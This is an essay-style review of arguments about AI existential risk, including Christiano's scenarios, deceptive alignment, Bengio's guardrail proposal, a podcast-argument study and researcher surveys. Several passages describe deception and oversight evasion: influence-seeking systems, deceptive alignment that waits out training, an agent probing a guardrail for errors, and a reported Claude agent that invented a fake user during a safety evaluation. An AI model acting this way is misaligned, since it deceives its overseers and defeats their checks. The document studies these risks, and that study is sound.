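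None of this undermines premise 1. Premise 2, that the systems will pursue objectives, no longer holds automatically, so premise 4 applies only to the agents that somebody chooses to build. Premise 5 is weaker too, because people guarding against a rogue agent would have services as capable as the agent.

Drexler still sees risks in such a world, because the same services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen people with bad intentions and speed up harmful uses of AI. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, also names misuse by malicious actors as a remaining concern.

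One objection is that some people might still want an agent even if services met all the needs of the productive economy. Somebody who wants more money in the bank would pay a great deal for a system that earns it in any way it can, with hardly any supervision. "Service" also includes programs that learn by trial and error in separate episodes, so the coffee robot would qualify if its owner asked for one cup within ten minutes. During those ten minutes, the robot would still gain by disabling its off switch. The time limit helps by reducing what the robot stands to gain from further power, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

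Developers also train one large general model, adapt it to thousands of jobs and often run it as an agent, whereas many of Drexler's readers imagined a separate system for each job. A language model that answers a single request still fits his description fairly well.

### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that AI would probably not go wrong in the stereotypical way, with a powerful, malicious system surprising its creators and quickly overpowering everyone. He described two other ways it could go wrong.

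In his first scenario, machine learning makes people much better at tasks with easily measured results, so institutions drift towards those tasks. Nobody builds a disobedient machine. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which ones work, because the result is easy to measure and arrives soon. But no quick measurement shows how well someone has helped Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice. As institutions drift, police forces lower the number of complaints by suppressing them, and investors see their profits rise while advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world.

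People correct the worst of these measures for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and they have to leave the corrections to trial and error too, again aimed at something easy to measure. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

This scenario keeps premise 1 but replaces the single agent of premise 2 with millions of systems, companies and agencies, each improving its own metric. Premise 3 survives in a narrower form, since the objectives are measurable stand-ins for what people want rather than arbitrary goals like making paperclips. The scenario doesn't need premise 4 as a claim about individual agents, because no single machine has to protect itself. Premise 5 remains, but complexity and competition prevent correction, rather than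 a machine defending its off switch. The catastrophe in premise 6 is a permanent loss of influence over the future, which could happen without extinction.

LeCun's best example in 2019 was that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks once it saw the effects. Christiano expects such corrections to succeed in the early stages, so the example isn't evidence against his view. But Christiano has no estimate of when corrections would stop succeeding, or evidence from a case where they did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits and institutions to keep up, so they would dispute that corrections will stop succeeding, and they could do so without making any claim about agents.

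### Goals nobody wrote down

Christiano's second scenario does include agents. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. If one of them is influence-seeking by a system that understands its situation, it will score well too, because doing what the trainers want is a good way to gain influence. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice then rewards seeming nice. He expects such systems to stay useful and look harmless until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock makes recovery impossible, when many of them could fail together.

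Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. To explain why it might do so often, he gives a version of the counting argument that Belrose and Pope attack, and it has the same weakness. He also notes that training changes a system gradually, so it might instil roughly the right goal before the system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

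Evan Hubinger and colleagues worked out the underlying problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and it may produce a network that is also an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, but people pursue food, comfort and status, and use contraception.

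Alignment can therefore fail in two ways. Outer alignment fails when the training objective isn't what people want, as with Russell's cancer-curing machine, and inner alignment fails when the trained system has a different objective from the one used to train it. Hubinger and colleagues think a network is more likely to become an optimiser when tasks vary so much that a general search does better than stored habits, and when training favours compact solutions, though they don't claim that every network will.

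The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, which is much the same as what Carlsmith later called scheming. It requires a system to care about what happens after its next modification, understand that training will modify it if it misbehaves, and expect the threat of modification to end.

Suppose a system values each instance of doing B at 1 point, while its trainers reward A. If it does B during training, it collects 1 point and the trainers then remove the tendency. If it does A until training ends, it has a 50% chance of doing B ten times afterwards without being stopped, so the expected value of waiting is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. A system that values only the present episode gains nothing by waiting, so it does B straight away and the trainers see the fault.

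Of all these researchers, Hubinger and colleagues keep the most of the classic argument. Premises 1, 4, 5 and 6 can stand unchanged. Premise 2 becomes a possible result of training rather than an assumption, and premise 3 no longer depends on anyone writing a bad objective. LeCun's reply that only foolish people would give a machine such an objective does not answer this version, in which nobody does. Belrose and Pope's objection still applies, because if trained networks have only a collection of habits that people summarise as a goal, there is no internal objective to go wrong.

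In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would want. But he remained very worried about future systems.

### How safety researchers divided the risk

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance, and they published the results in 2021. They wrote to 135 people, mostly at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied. Respondents had to imagine that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say how probable it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

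- **Superintelligence:** one hostile system rapidly becomes able to dominate the world, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky described.
- **Influence-seeking:** training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, as in Christiano's second scenario.
- **Easy measurements:** AI systems pursue what people can measure, as in his first.
- **War:** developments in AI make a war between humans worse.
- **Misuse:** somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.

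The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. The scenario with the classic argument's agent did not stand out, although it had received far more attention than the rest. Half the respondents who estimated this superintelligence scenario put it between about 5% and 20%. But at least one respondent per scenario gave it 70% or more, and the typical respondent reported a confidence of only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

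Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Some may have come to doubt its premises, while others may have decided that a different catastrophe would happen first. Respondents had not dismissed misaligned AI in general, since the median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined 50%.

The survey can't show how many people stop worrying when they give up the classic agent. Its questions were conditional on a catastrophe occurring, so someone who thought the chance of one was tiny could give the same answers as someone who expected one within ten years. The survey also covered only safety researchers, and anyone who had stopped worrying altogether might well have left for another job.

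Keeping a conclusion after dropping the original argument for it also looks suspicious. Garfinkel warned that people who took so long to notice problems in the old arguments should doubt their ability to judge the new ones. One defence is that the old arguments were not so much wrong as applied too literally, and that the newer ones add premises and evidence to the same basic ideas. This defence fits Hubinger and colleagues' paper well but fits Christiano's first scenario badly, because hardly anything in that scenario comes from Bostrom.

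### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano has since moved closer to the picture he rejected. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*. He and Hinton argued that current training rewards systems for high scores, which is not the same as teaching them to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent that invented a fake user during a safety evaluation to win support for its malicious code.

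Christiano (2026) had set out the reasoning two months earlier in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, written when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train agents "to get as much reward as they can". This could lead the agents to seek power and hide their actions in pursuit of goals that correlated with reward during training. He also thought that AI might soon automate AI research completely. If it did, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

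So premise 2 returns to the argument, now about agents that companies deliberately train to achieve results, and so does the sudden jump that Garfinkel doubted. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described Christiano as a longstanding believer in relatively gradual progress. His change of view is consistent with his earlier essay, where he wrote that if progress were fast enough his expectations would "start to look more like the caricature". Turner's caution still applies, since a network trained with a reward need not pursue that reward. But Christiano's weaker claim requires only that the network have some goal that led to reward in training and conflicts with human control.

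He also restated premise 5, saying that systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Because a jump in ability might take only months, he wanted developers to stop training bigger and smarter models now, until they had the means to slow down later.

His estimates cover different outcomes and periods. In September he put the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and called these figures subjective. In a November interview, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, quotes him in Toronto as saying "maybe 20 percent", but that figure covered any disaster from misaligned AI that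 would stop people going about their lives within a year, including collateral damage. He compared the risk of takeover to a coin flip for a scenario in which companies built AI as fast and as carelessly as they could.

### Taking the agency out

Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the 2019 thread with LeCun and Russell, agrees with many sceptics that the danger depends on the kind of AI people build. He is alarmed because companies are building the dangerous kind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues observe that the leading companies increasingly aim for general agents that plan, act and pursue goals across almost every task a person can do. He keeps premises 3 to 6 as a warning about such agents and denies only that advanced AI has to take this form.

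He proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which has two parts. The first, a world model, generates theories that might explain the data. The second answers questions by working out what those theories imply, and it gives probabilities instead of relying on a single theory. For example, if asked whether a drug will damage the liver, it might answer 3%. Engineers would train the system to explain the world, not to imitate or please people.

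This design is stricter than Karnofsky's tool AI. It partly avoids Yudkowsky's objection that a tool must choose what to tell its user, because a system that only estimates the probability of a statement someone else wrote has less room to influence the user.

A programmer could turn it into an agent without much difficulty, though, by listing a hundred possible actions, asking it which is most likely to bring in money, carrying out that action and repeating the process. Gwern's 2016 essay on tool AI gave two reasons to expect people to do this. An agent that doesn't have to wait for human approval is faster, and so more profitable. It can also become more intelligent, because it can choose which experiments to run and which data to learn from. Companies are now interested in agents, as we would expect if this objection is right.

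Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to supply some of what people want from agents by speeding up scientific research, including safety research. They also propose using it as a guardrail for agents that people build anyway, even untrustworthy ones. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit.

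The guardrail has to stay accurate even when an agent is searching for its errors. Suppose it passes one harmful plan in 10,000. If an agent tried 20,000 harmful plans and the errors were independent, the chance that the guardrail passed at least one would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. An agent that submitted them all would be noticed, but one that could predict the guardrail's answers would submit only the plan that passes. Bengio himself raised this problem with fixed judges in 2019.

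The explicit uncertainty in his design is meant to help here. The system should give some weight to theories that predict harm from an unfamiliar plan, and a cautious limit would then block the plan. That limit would also block some harmless and profitable plans, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to raise it or leave the guardrail off. Bengio and colleagues address their proposal to policymakers as well as developers.

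## A count of the premises on which public debates divide

LeCun, Mitchell and Christiano are prominent and have unusually well-developed positions, so their reasons may not be typical. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Truong, Puranam and Koçak, who study organisations and management, tried to count the reasons people give in public. They used the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with researchers, executives, writers and others. The paper's revised version of September 2026 covers episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

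### How the count works

Language models did most of the work. At each stage DeepSeek and Claude performed the same task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and settled on a final version. The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. From each summary they extracted chains of reasoning, which consist of a conclusion and the premises that support it. They gave every premise one of five labels:

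- Factual: something is or was the case. A perpetual motion machine is impossible.
- Forecast: something will happen. Superintelligence will arrive gradually.
- Causal: one thing leads to another or prevents it. Better AI systems are more controllable, which makes them safer.
- Definitional: something counts as something else. Controlling a superintelligence for ever amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine".
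- Evaluative: something is good or bad. Destroying the foundations of society would be terrible.

The models also sorted the conclusions by topic and attitude. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk, which makes 87 × 106 = 9,222 pairs. Truong and colleagues removed 40 pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, leaving 9,182.

The models checked whether one speaker could consistently hold both conclusions in each pair, and classified 7,526 pairs, or 82%, as inconsistent. They then searched these for clashing premises, which Truong and colleagues call divergences. A root divergence is one that would remain even if the speakers settled their other disagreements. Suppose one person expects superintelligence in 2200 and thinks safety research can wait, while another expects it in 2030 and thinks the research is urgent. Agreeing on the date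 would also settle whether the research is urgent, so the date is the root. A pair can have several roots. The models found 12,761 roots in 7,477 pairs, about 1.7 per pair, and no clashing premises in the other 49 inconsistent pairs.

### What the roots are about

If clashes fell at random among the premises, each label would have the same share of the roots as of the premises. On existential risk the shares differ considerably:

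| Label | Share of premises | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, and a single optimistic conclusion can appear in more than a hundred pairs. Truong and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the conclusions. The excess of causal roots is 11.5 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 16.9), and the excess of forecasts is 15.0 points (11.1 to 19.0). Only the definitional difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

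People support their arguments with facts that nobody disputes, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. These raise the share of factual premises but never produce a clash, which makes the low figure for facts less surprising. The more useful result is that causal claims and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the roots, while few roots concern values.

Sceptics on the podcast don't appear to mind extinction less than others do. A count of stated premises could miss people's values, which they may seldom state in an interview, but Truong and colleagues note that their models also supply unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluative premises in the data were unstated. They also cite an adversarial collaboration between opposing experts that reached a similar conclusion. The method can find disputes about values when people have them, since 29.6% of the roots were evaluative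 in the debate on whether AI companions are good for human relationships.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The main worked example compares two Lex Fridman Podcast interviews, LeCun's in episode 416 and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's in episode 431. Yampolskiy opens his interview (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) by saying that he sees no good long-term outcome for humanity if people create general superintelligences. In the chain the models extracted, he argues that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. He also argues that a system that modifies itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody could guarantee its properties. In his own chain, LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

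The models found seven divergences between them and labelled three as roots:

- A forecast: will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- A causal claim: can good AI systems stop rogue ones, so that people can recover from a failure?
- A factual claim: people have always found countermeasures to new technology, but does that history apply to a risk that allows no second chance?

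The pair also shows how the baseline works. Of the 23 premises in the two chains, 12 are factual, 7 causal, 3 forecasts and 1 definitional. Forecasts are 13% of the premises but a third of the roots. Truong and colleagues write that both men treat extinction as unacceptable, which is surely right, but the models could not have found a clash of values here because neither chain contains an evaluative premise.

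All three roots concern premise 5 of the classic argument, that people will not manage to correct or stop a dangerous system in time. If the models are right, LeCun and Yampolskiy do not fundamentally disagree about the kind of machine people will build. But LeCun does discuss the kind of machine in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he agrees with his critics that language models are not controllable. He says a system that works by optimising an objective would be controllable, because its makers could write guardrails such as "obey humans" into the objective.

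The models did record this claim, and they matched it against Yampolskiy's view that no method can verify with certainty a system that modifies itself. They then classified the disagreement as a consequence of the forecast about gradual progress. That looks wrong by the study's own test, because Yampolskiy could come to agree that progress would be gradual and still doubt that anyone can verify a machine that rewrites itself. The problem is easy to miss because the models described the forecast as a choice between "gradual and manageable" and "inherently uncontrollable" development, which already includes the question of control. With a narrower wording, the dispute about LeCun's preferred architecture would probably have been a fourth root.

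The interview also shows more agreement than the chains do. LeCun told Fridman that designing guardrails would not be simple, that there was no silver bullet, and that nobody would have a mathematical proof of safety. So he agrees with Yampolskiy that a guarantee is impossible, but denies that people need one. He expects guardrails to fail sometimes and engineers to fix them, as they did over decades with jet engines, and he called it "ridiculous" to think that getting them slightly wrong would kill everyone. Yampolskiy thinks such a mistake would allow no second chance. The disputes about rogue systems and about countermeasures both depend on whether people could recover from a mistake like this, so they may be one root.

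The chain also contains a small error. The models attribute to LeCun the claim that people have no significant incentive to give AI a desire to dominate. Fridman said that while paraphrasing LeCun's view, and LeCun answered that there were all kinds of incentives to make AI submissive. The paraphrase hardly misrepresents him. The human reviewers checked 200 chains, reported no invented content and had no reservations about 196 of them. But they compared the chains with the models' summaries of the interviews, so they would not have noticed an error that was already in a summary.

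Their check also covered the extraction of chains, not the choice of roots. For the later stages, the main evidence of reliability is agreement between the models. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict 74.2% of the time and located it in exactly the same premises 59.9% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they gave it the same label 84.6% of the time. The broad pattern in the table could hold despite many individual mistakes, but a single pair's list of roots deserves less confidence.

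### Objections to design and objections to capability

Truong and colleagues also had the models group chains that rely on the same causal story, which produced 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic arguments about existential risk. They arranged these under broad questions and did not sort them by which premise of the classic argument each one denies. Their descriptions are detailed enough to do so for the main objections:

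| Optimistic argument | Chains | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | Premise 1, at least for now |
| AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger is human misuse | 8 | Premise 2, the assumed agent |
| AI is designed rather than evolved, so it lacks drives such as self-preservation | 6 | Either premise 4 or the assumed agent |
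| Real intelligence weighs many goals and would not pursue a single catastrophic one | 4 | Premise 3, that almost any goal is possible |
| People can oversee AI systems and switch them off | 4 | Premise 5 |
| A machine can be highly intelligent without being autonomous | 3 | Premise 2, the assumed agent |
| Rival AI systems will keep one another in check | 3 | Premise 5 |
| Predictions of doom are unfalsifiable and contradict themselves | 2 | The method |

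The most common single objection is about capability, but more chains are about the kind of machine, with 21 across the tool, evolution, single-goal and autonomy arguments. These numbers are small, and some of the other optimistic arguments don't reject any premise. In six chains, for example, guests argue that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other threats than to destroy it.

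The ten speakers who saw no near-term path described AI as confined to particular domains. That is no longer a good description, so they have more reason to reconsider than the speakers who rely on AI's lack of evolved drives.

That argument about evolution is hard to classify because it can mean two things. A speaker who thinks only evolution could give a machine a reason to protect itself is rejecting the inference, since the coffee robot has such a reason without having evolved. But a speaker may instead mean that designers, unlike evolution, can choose not to build a machine that pursues a goal regardless of the consequences, which is an objection to the assumed agent.

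One pessimistic argument starts from nearly the same premise. The speaker agrees that evolution gave animals their drive for self-preservation, that artificial minds need not have it, and that whether they do depends on how people design them. The speaker concludes that self-preservation is a risk because somebody might choose the wrong design. So people can agree about where drives come from and still disagree about the danger, because they expect designers to make different choices.

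The most common pessimistic argument is close to the classic one. In 14 chains from 12 speakers, a misaligned superintelligence pursues its own objectives, acquires sub-goals such as self-preservation, and leaves no room for humans. Many other pessimistic chains do not assume such an agent. In 11 of them, technology in general advances faster than human wisdom and control, and in seven, a few companies or governments use powerful AI to control everyone else.

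Truong and colleagues summarise the whole dispute as "Design versus Emergence". In their account, optimists think of AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control its behaviour, while pessimists think its capabilities and failures will exceed human foresight. This distinction fits Yampolskiy's position well, and also Hubinger's worry that training may produce goals nobody wrote down. It fits Russell's argument less well, because every part of his coffee robot is designed and its makers could have predicted its behaviour with a short calculation.

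### Premises nobody stated

For 76% of the conclusions, the models supplied at least one supporting premise that the speaker had not stated. They treated any premise needed to connect the stated premises to the conclusion as part of the speaker's reasoning, on the assumption that the speaker is coherent. This is often harmless. For example, Yampolskiy never explicitly says that nobody has kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely, but his argument plainly relies on it.

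Coherence is a poor guide to an unstated premise when more than one would fit. The argument about evolved drives, for example, is coherent whether the speaker rejects the inference or the assumed agent. An interviewer could ask which, but a model has to guess, and the chain it extracts will be just as coherent if the guess is wrong.

Even an accurate chain would not settle the matter, because the study has no label for claims about agent architecture. The "causal" label covers the claims that AI without evolved drives has no motive to harm people, that guardrails will improve step by step, and that good AI systems can defeat bad ones, which concern the machine, its engineers and the wider world respectively. The 40.1% figure therefore can't show how many guests reject the classic argument's reasoning and how many reject the kind of agent it assumes. It also leaves out some claims about architecture.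 For example, the models gave the label "factual" to LeCun's statement that objective-driven systems can include guardrails, although he was still proposing to build those systems.

Objections to the method have no separate label either. In another of the study's examples, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that claims about existential risk are untestable and internally contradictory, while Yudkowsky describes how an AI might find security flaws, reach a less closely watched group of computers and improve itself there unobserved. The models labelled the dispute over testability "factual". Some of the models' other labels fell outside the five permitted types. Truong and colleagues recoded some of these by hand, and put disputes about whether anyone can validly assign a probability to catastrophe under "evaluative". The same kind of objection can therefore be labelled factual in one pair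 and evaluative in another. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief.

### Whose disagreements these are

Fridman chose his guests, and many work in fields other than AI, so they are not a sample of AI researchers. One of the pairs on existential risk sets the film director Alex Garland against the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Four of the pessimistic chains follow the plot of *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, in which a creation turns on its makers. The count gives an AI researcher's objection to the classic argument the same weight as a novelist's hopes for AI if each appears in one chain.

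The interviews also span eight years, and the study pairs them without regard to date. For example, it pairs the chip designer Jim Keller (episode 70) with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (episode 475). Some of the conflicting forecasts may therefore come from people who knew different things about AI when they spoke. A sceptic who doubted in 2019 that machines would soon rival people did not necessarily disagree with someone who expected it in 2025.

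Truong and colleagues have deposited their outputs for every pair, so another researcher could build on them without extracting the chains again. That researcher could relabel the causal roots by whether they concern the machine's design, its capability or people's response, and could restrict the count to AI researchers interviewed in the same year.

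## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers found

Podcast guests are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think, since many of them work in other fields. Surveys reach thousands of people who have never argued about AI risk in public, though they reveal less about each person. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run a series of surveys asking machine-learning researchers about the future of AI. Katja Grace, who leads the series, listed surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in the group's October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, and described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

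### Russell's argument as a survey question

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) showed some respondents a short version of the classic argument in Russell's own words. Russell writes that the main concern is "the ability to make high-quality decisions", not consciousness. By a high-quality decision he means one whose outcome has a high expected utility. He argues that the utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will want to keep existing and to gain computing power and other resources, because these help it succeed at its task.

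Russell then explains why a slightly wrong utility function could matter so much. The system is "optimizing a function of n variables", but its objective depends on only *k* of them. It will often set the other variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

Suppose a system divides 10 units of water between a factory, which gets *x*, and a river, which keeps *y*. Its objective is the factory's output, which depends only on *x*, so *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. The best solution for that objective is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, which leaves the river dry. People who cared about both might have scored each plan by *x* × *y* and chosen 5 units for each.

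This is the fixed-objective agent of the classic argument, together with premises 3 and 4. AI Impacts asked whether the argument "points at an important problem", how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard it is. The last two questions asked for a comparison with other problems in AI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives these answers:

| Question | Low | Middle | High |
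|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | 18% not real or not important | 24% moderately important | 58% very important or among the most important in the field |
| Is it valuable to work on today? | 40% less or much less valuable | 33% as valuable | 27% more or much more valuable |
| Is it hard? | 14% easier or much easier | 29% as hard | 57% harder or much harder |

Only 4% of the AI researchers surveyed said the alignment problem was not a real problem. The share who placed it among the most important problems in the field rose from 5% in 2016 to 21% in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that this share fell to 13% in the 2023 survey, in which another 41% called the problem very important.

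In 2022, 40% of respondents thought the problem less valuable to work on today than other problems, while only 18% denied that it was important. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% thought it important but less valuable to work on now. We would expect this answer from people who accept Russell's reasoning but think the machine it assumes is a long way off. Russell read Ng's remark about Mars this way. Some respondents may instead have thought the problem too hard to make progress on.

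Agreeing that an argument "points at an important problem" is also a weak endorsement of it. LeCun told Russell in 2019 that people must update a machine's objectives whenever bad effects appear, so he could have answered "very important" without changing his position. Another respondent might have been thinking of a news feed that maximises clicks and had no opinion on whether a machine would resist being switched off. Because Russell's summary combines a claim about bad objectives with one about self-preservation, the answers can't show which claim respondents accepted.

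Still, these results make it unlikely that most researchers reject the argument outright. AI Impacts did not ask whether anyone would build the kind of agent the argument assumes, so respondents who found that agent unrealistic could still call the problem important.

### Risk estimates

In all three published surveys, the median respondent put the probability that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" at 5%. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave this outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it no chance. The share giving it at least a 10% chance fell to 38% in 2023.

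These estimates are compatible with the answers about Russell's argument if most respondents think a badly specified optimiser would be dangerous but expect people to avoid building one or to stop it in time. Respondents don't seem to be relying on slow progress after AI reaches human level. In 2022, 54% gave at least about an even chance to the argument that AI doing its own research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Chollet's dismissal of an intelligence explosion is therefore not the usual view in the field.

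The estimates depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked one random group how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It asked another group how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second, even though the second outcome is a special case of the first and so can't be more probable.

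In 2022, when each group had about 150 people, AI Impacts thought chance might explain this. But the medians were the same in 2023, when the groups had 661 and 1,321 people and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. A better explanation is AI Impacts' other suggestion, that a more specific story can seem more likely because it is easier to picture. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked.

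Another set of questions in 2023 came closer to separating the premises by asking respondents how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance.

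So most respondents expected systems to pursue goals inventively, roughly as premise 2 requires, but were less ready to expect the behaviour that premise 4 predicts. They may have doubted that having goals would lead a system to seek power, or expected designers to prevent such behaviour by 2043. They may also have been thinking of goals that a user sets for a single task, which would give a system little reason to gain power.

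### Objections about timing

In 2016, AI Impacts also asked whether people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding the research, and 74 respondents described what they thought the main misunderstandings were, with some naming more than one. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the present rate of progress, nine that they underestimate how far AI is from handling open-ended tasks, and ten that they overestimate current systems in some other way.

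Objections to the imagined machine's nature or behaviour were less common, with 22 mentions against 32 for capability or distance. Eleven respondents mentioned the idea that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, six the expectation that it will be human-like or sentient, and five the belief that it will "go outside its programming". The last objection does not answer Russell, whose coffee robot never goes outside its programming, unless the researcher means that nobody would program a robot that way.

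Objections that advanced AI is far off have weakened as researchers' own forecasts have moved closer. In 2022, survey respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, Grace and colleagues found that the date had moved to 2047.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a narrower question about capability in a survey of 475 people, which accompanied the report of a panel led by Francesca Rossi (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of respondents worked in academia, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In the survey, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel's researchers pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning and continual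 learning.

This answer rejects only one way of building the machine described in premise 1. LeCun and Byrnes both expect the most capable AI to differ greatly from a language model, but they disagree about whether it would be dangerous. The figure also reflects views at the time it was collected, although it is unclear whether later successes contradict it, as with Chollet's view of language models.

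### An open question about worries

Only 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2022 took part in its survey, and only 15% in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey leaned towards an alarmist view. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

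Their own survey is the newest to be published, although they ran it in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses, with a response rate of 7.6%. In one open question, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%).

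O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than a potential superintelligence. Their survey question doesn't fully support this conclusion, because researchers had to name their single greatest worry. A researcher who put extinction at 5% and deepfakes at near certainty could reasonably have answered "deepfakes". The 3% is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts estimates. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted alignment and control separately, and another 4% of answers mentioned that worry.

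Some answers do show why the respondent was not worried about a takeover. One person wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and instead feared what people would do with much less intelligent systems. Many of the podcast guests also ranked human misuse above machine goals. But this respondent didn't say whether a rogue system is impossible, unlikely or just less urgent, and researchers can't ask follow-up questions in a survey that collects one sentence from each of thousands of people.

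### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Three-quarters said at some point in the interview that people would eventually build AI with roughly the cognitive abilities needed for any human job, though many thought it would take more than 50 years.

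Gates presented two parts of the classic argument separately, using an imaginary AI chief executive as the example. Its owner tells it to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people, keep the company solvent and try not to cause side effects. The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. In the instrumental-incentives argument, the chief executive notices that its plans would fail if it were shut down. Gates told interviewees that nobody had given this system a survival instinct. If it needs human approval for a plan and the humans want a one-page memo, it can also leave out whatever might make them refuse.

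Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58%) said at some point that it was valid. Of the 91 who responded to the argument about incentives, 55 (60%) said the same of that argument. But many of the researchers were not settled in their views. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid in the same conversation. At least 15 did the same with the incentives argument.

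The most common objections to the incentives argument were that nobody would design the system's objective in a way that caused the problem, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. Objections to the alignment argument included these:

- Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, which gives some idea of how bad the machine version could be.
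- People will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
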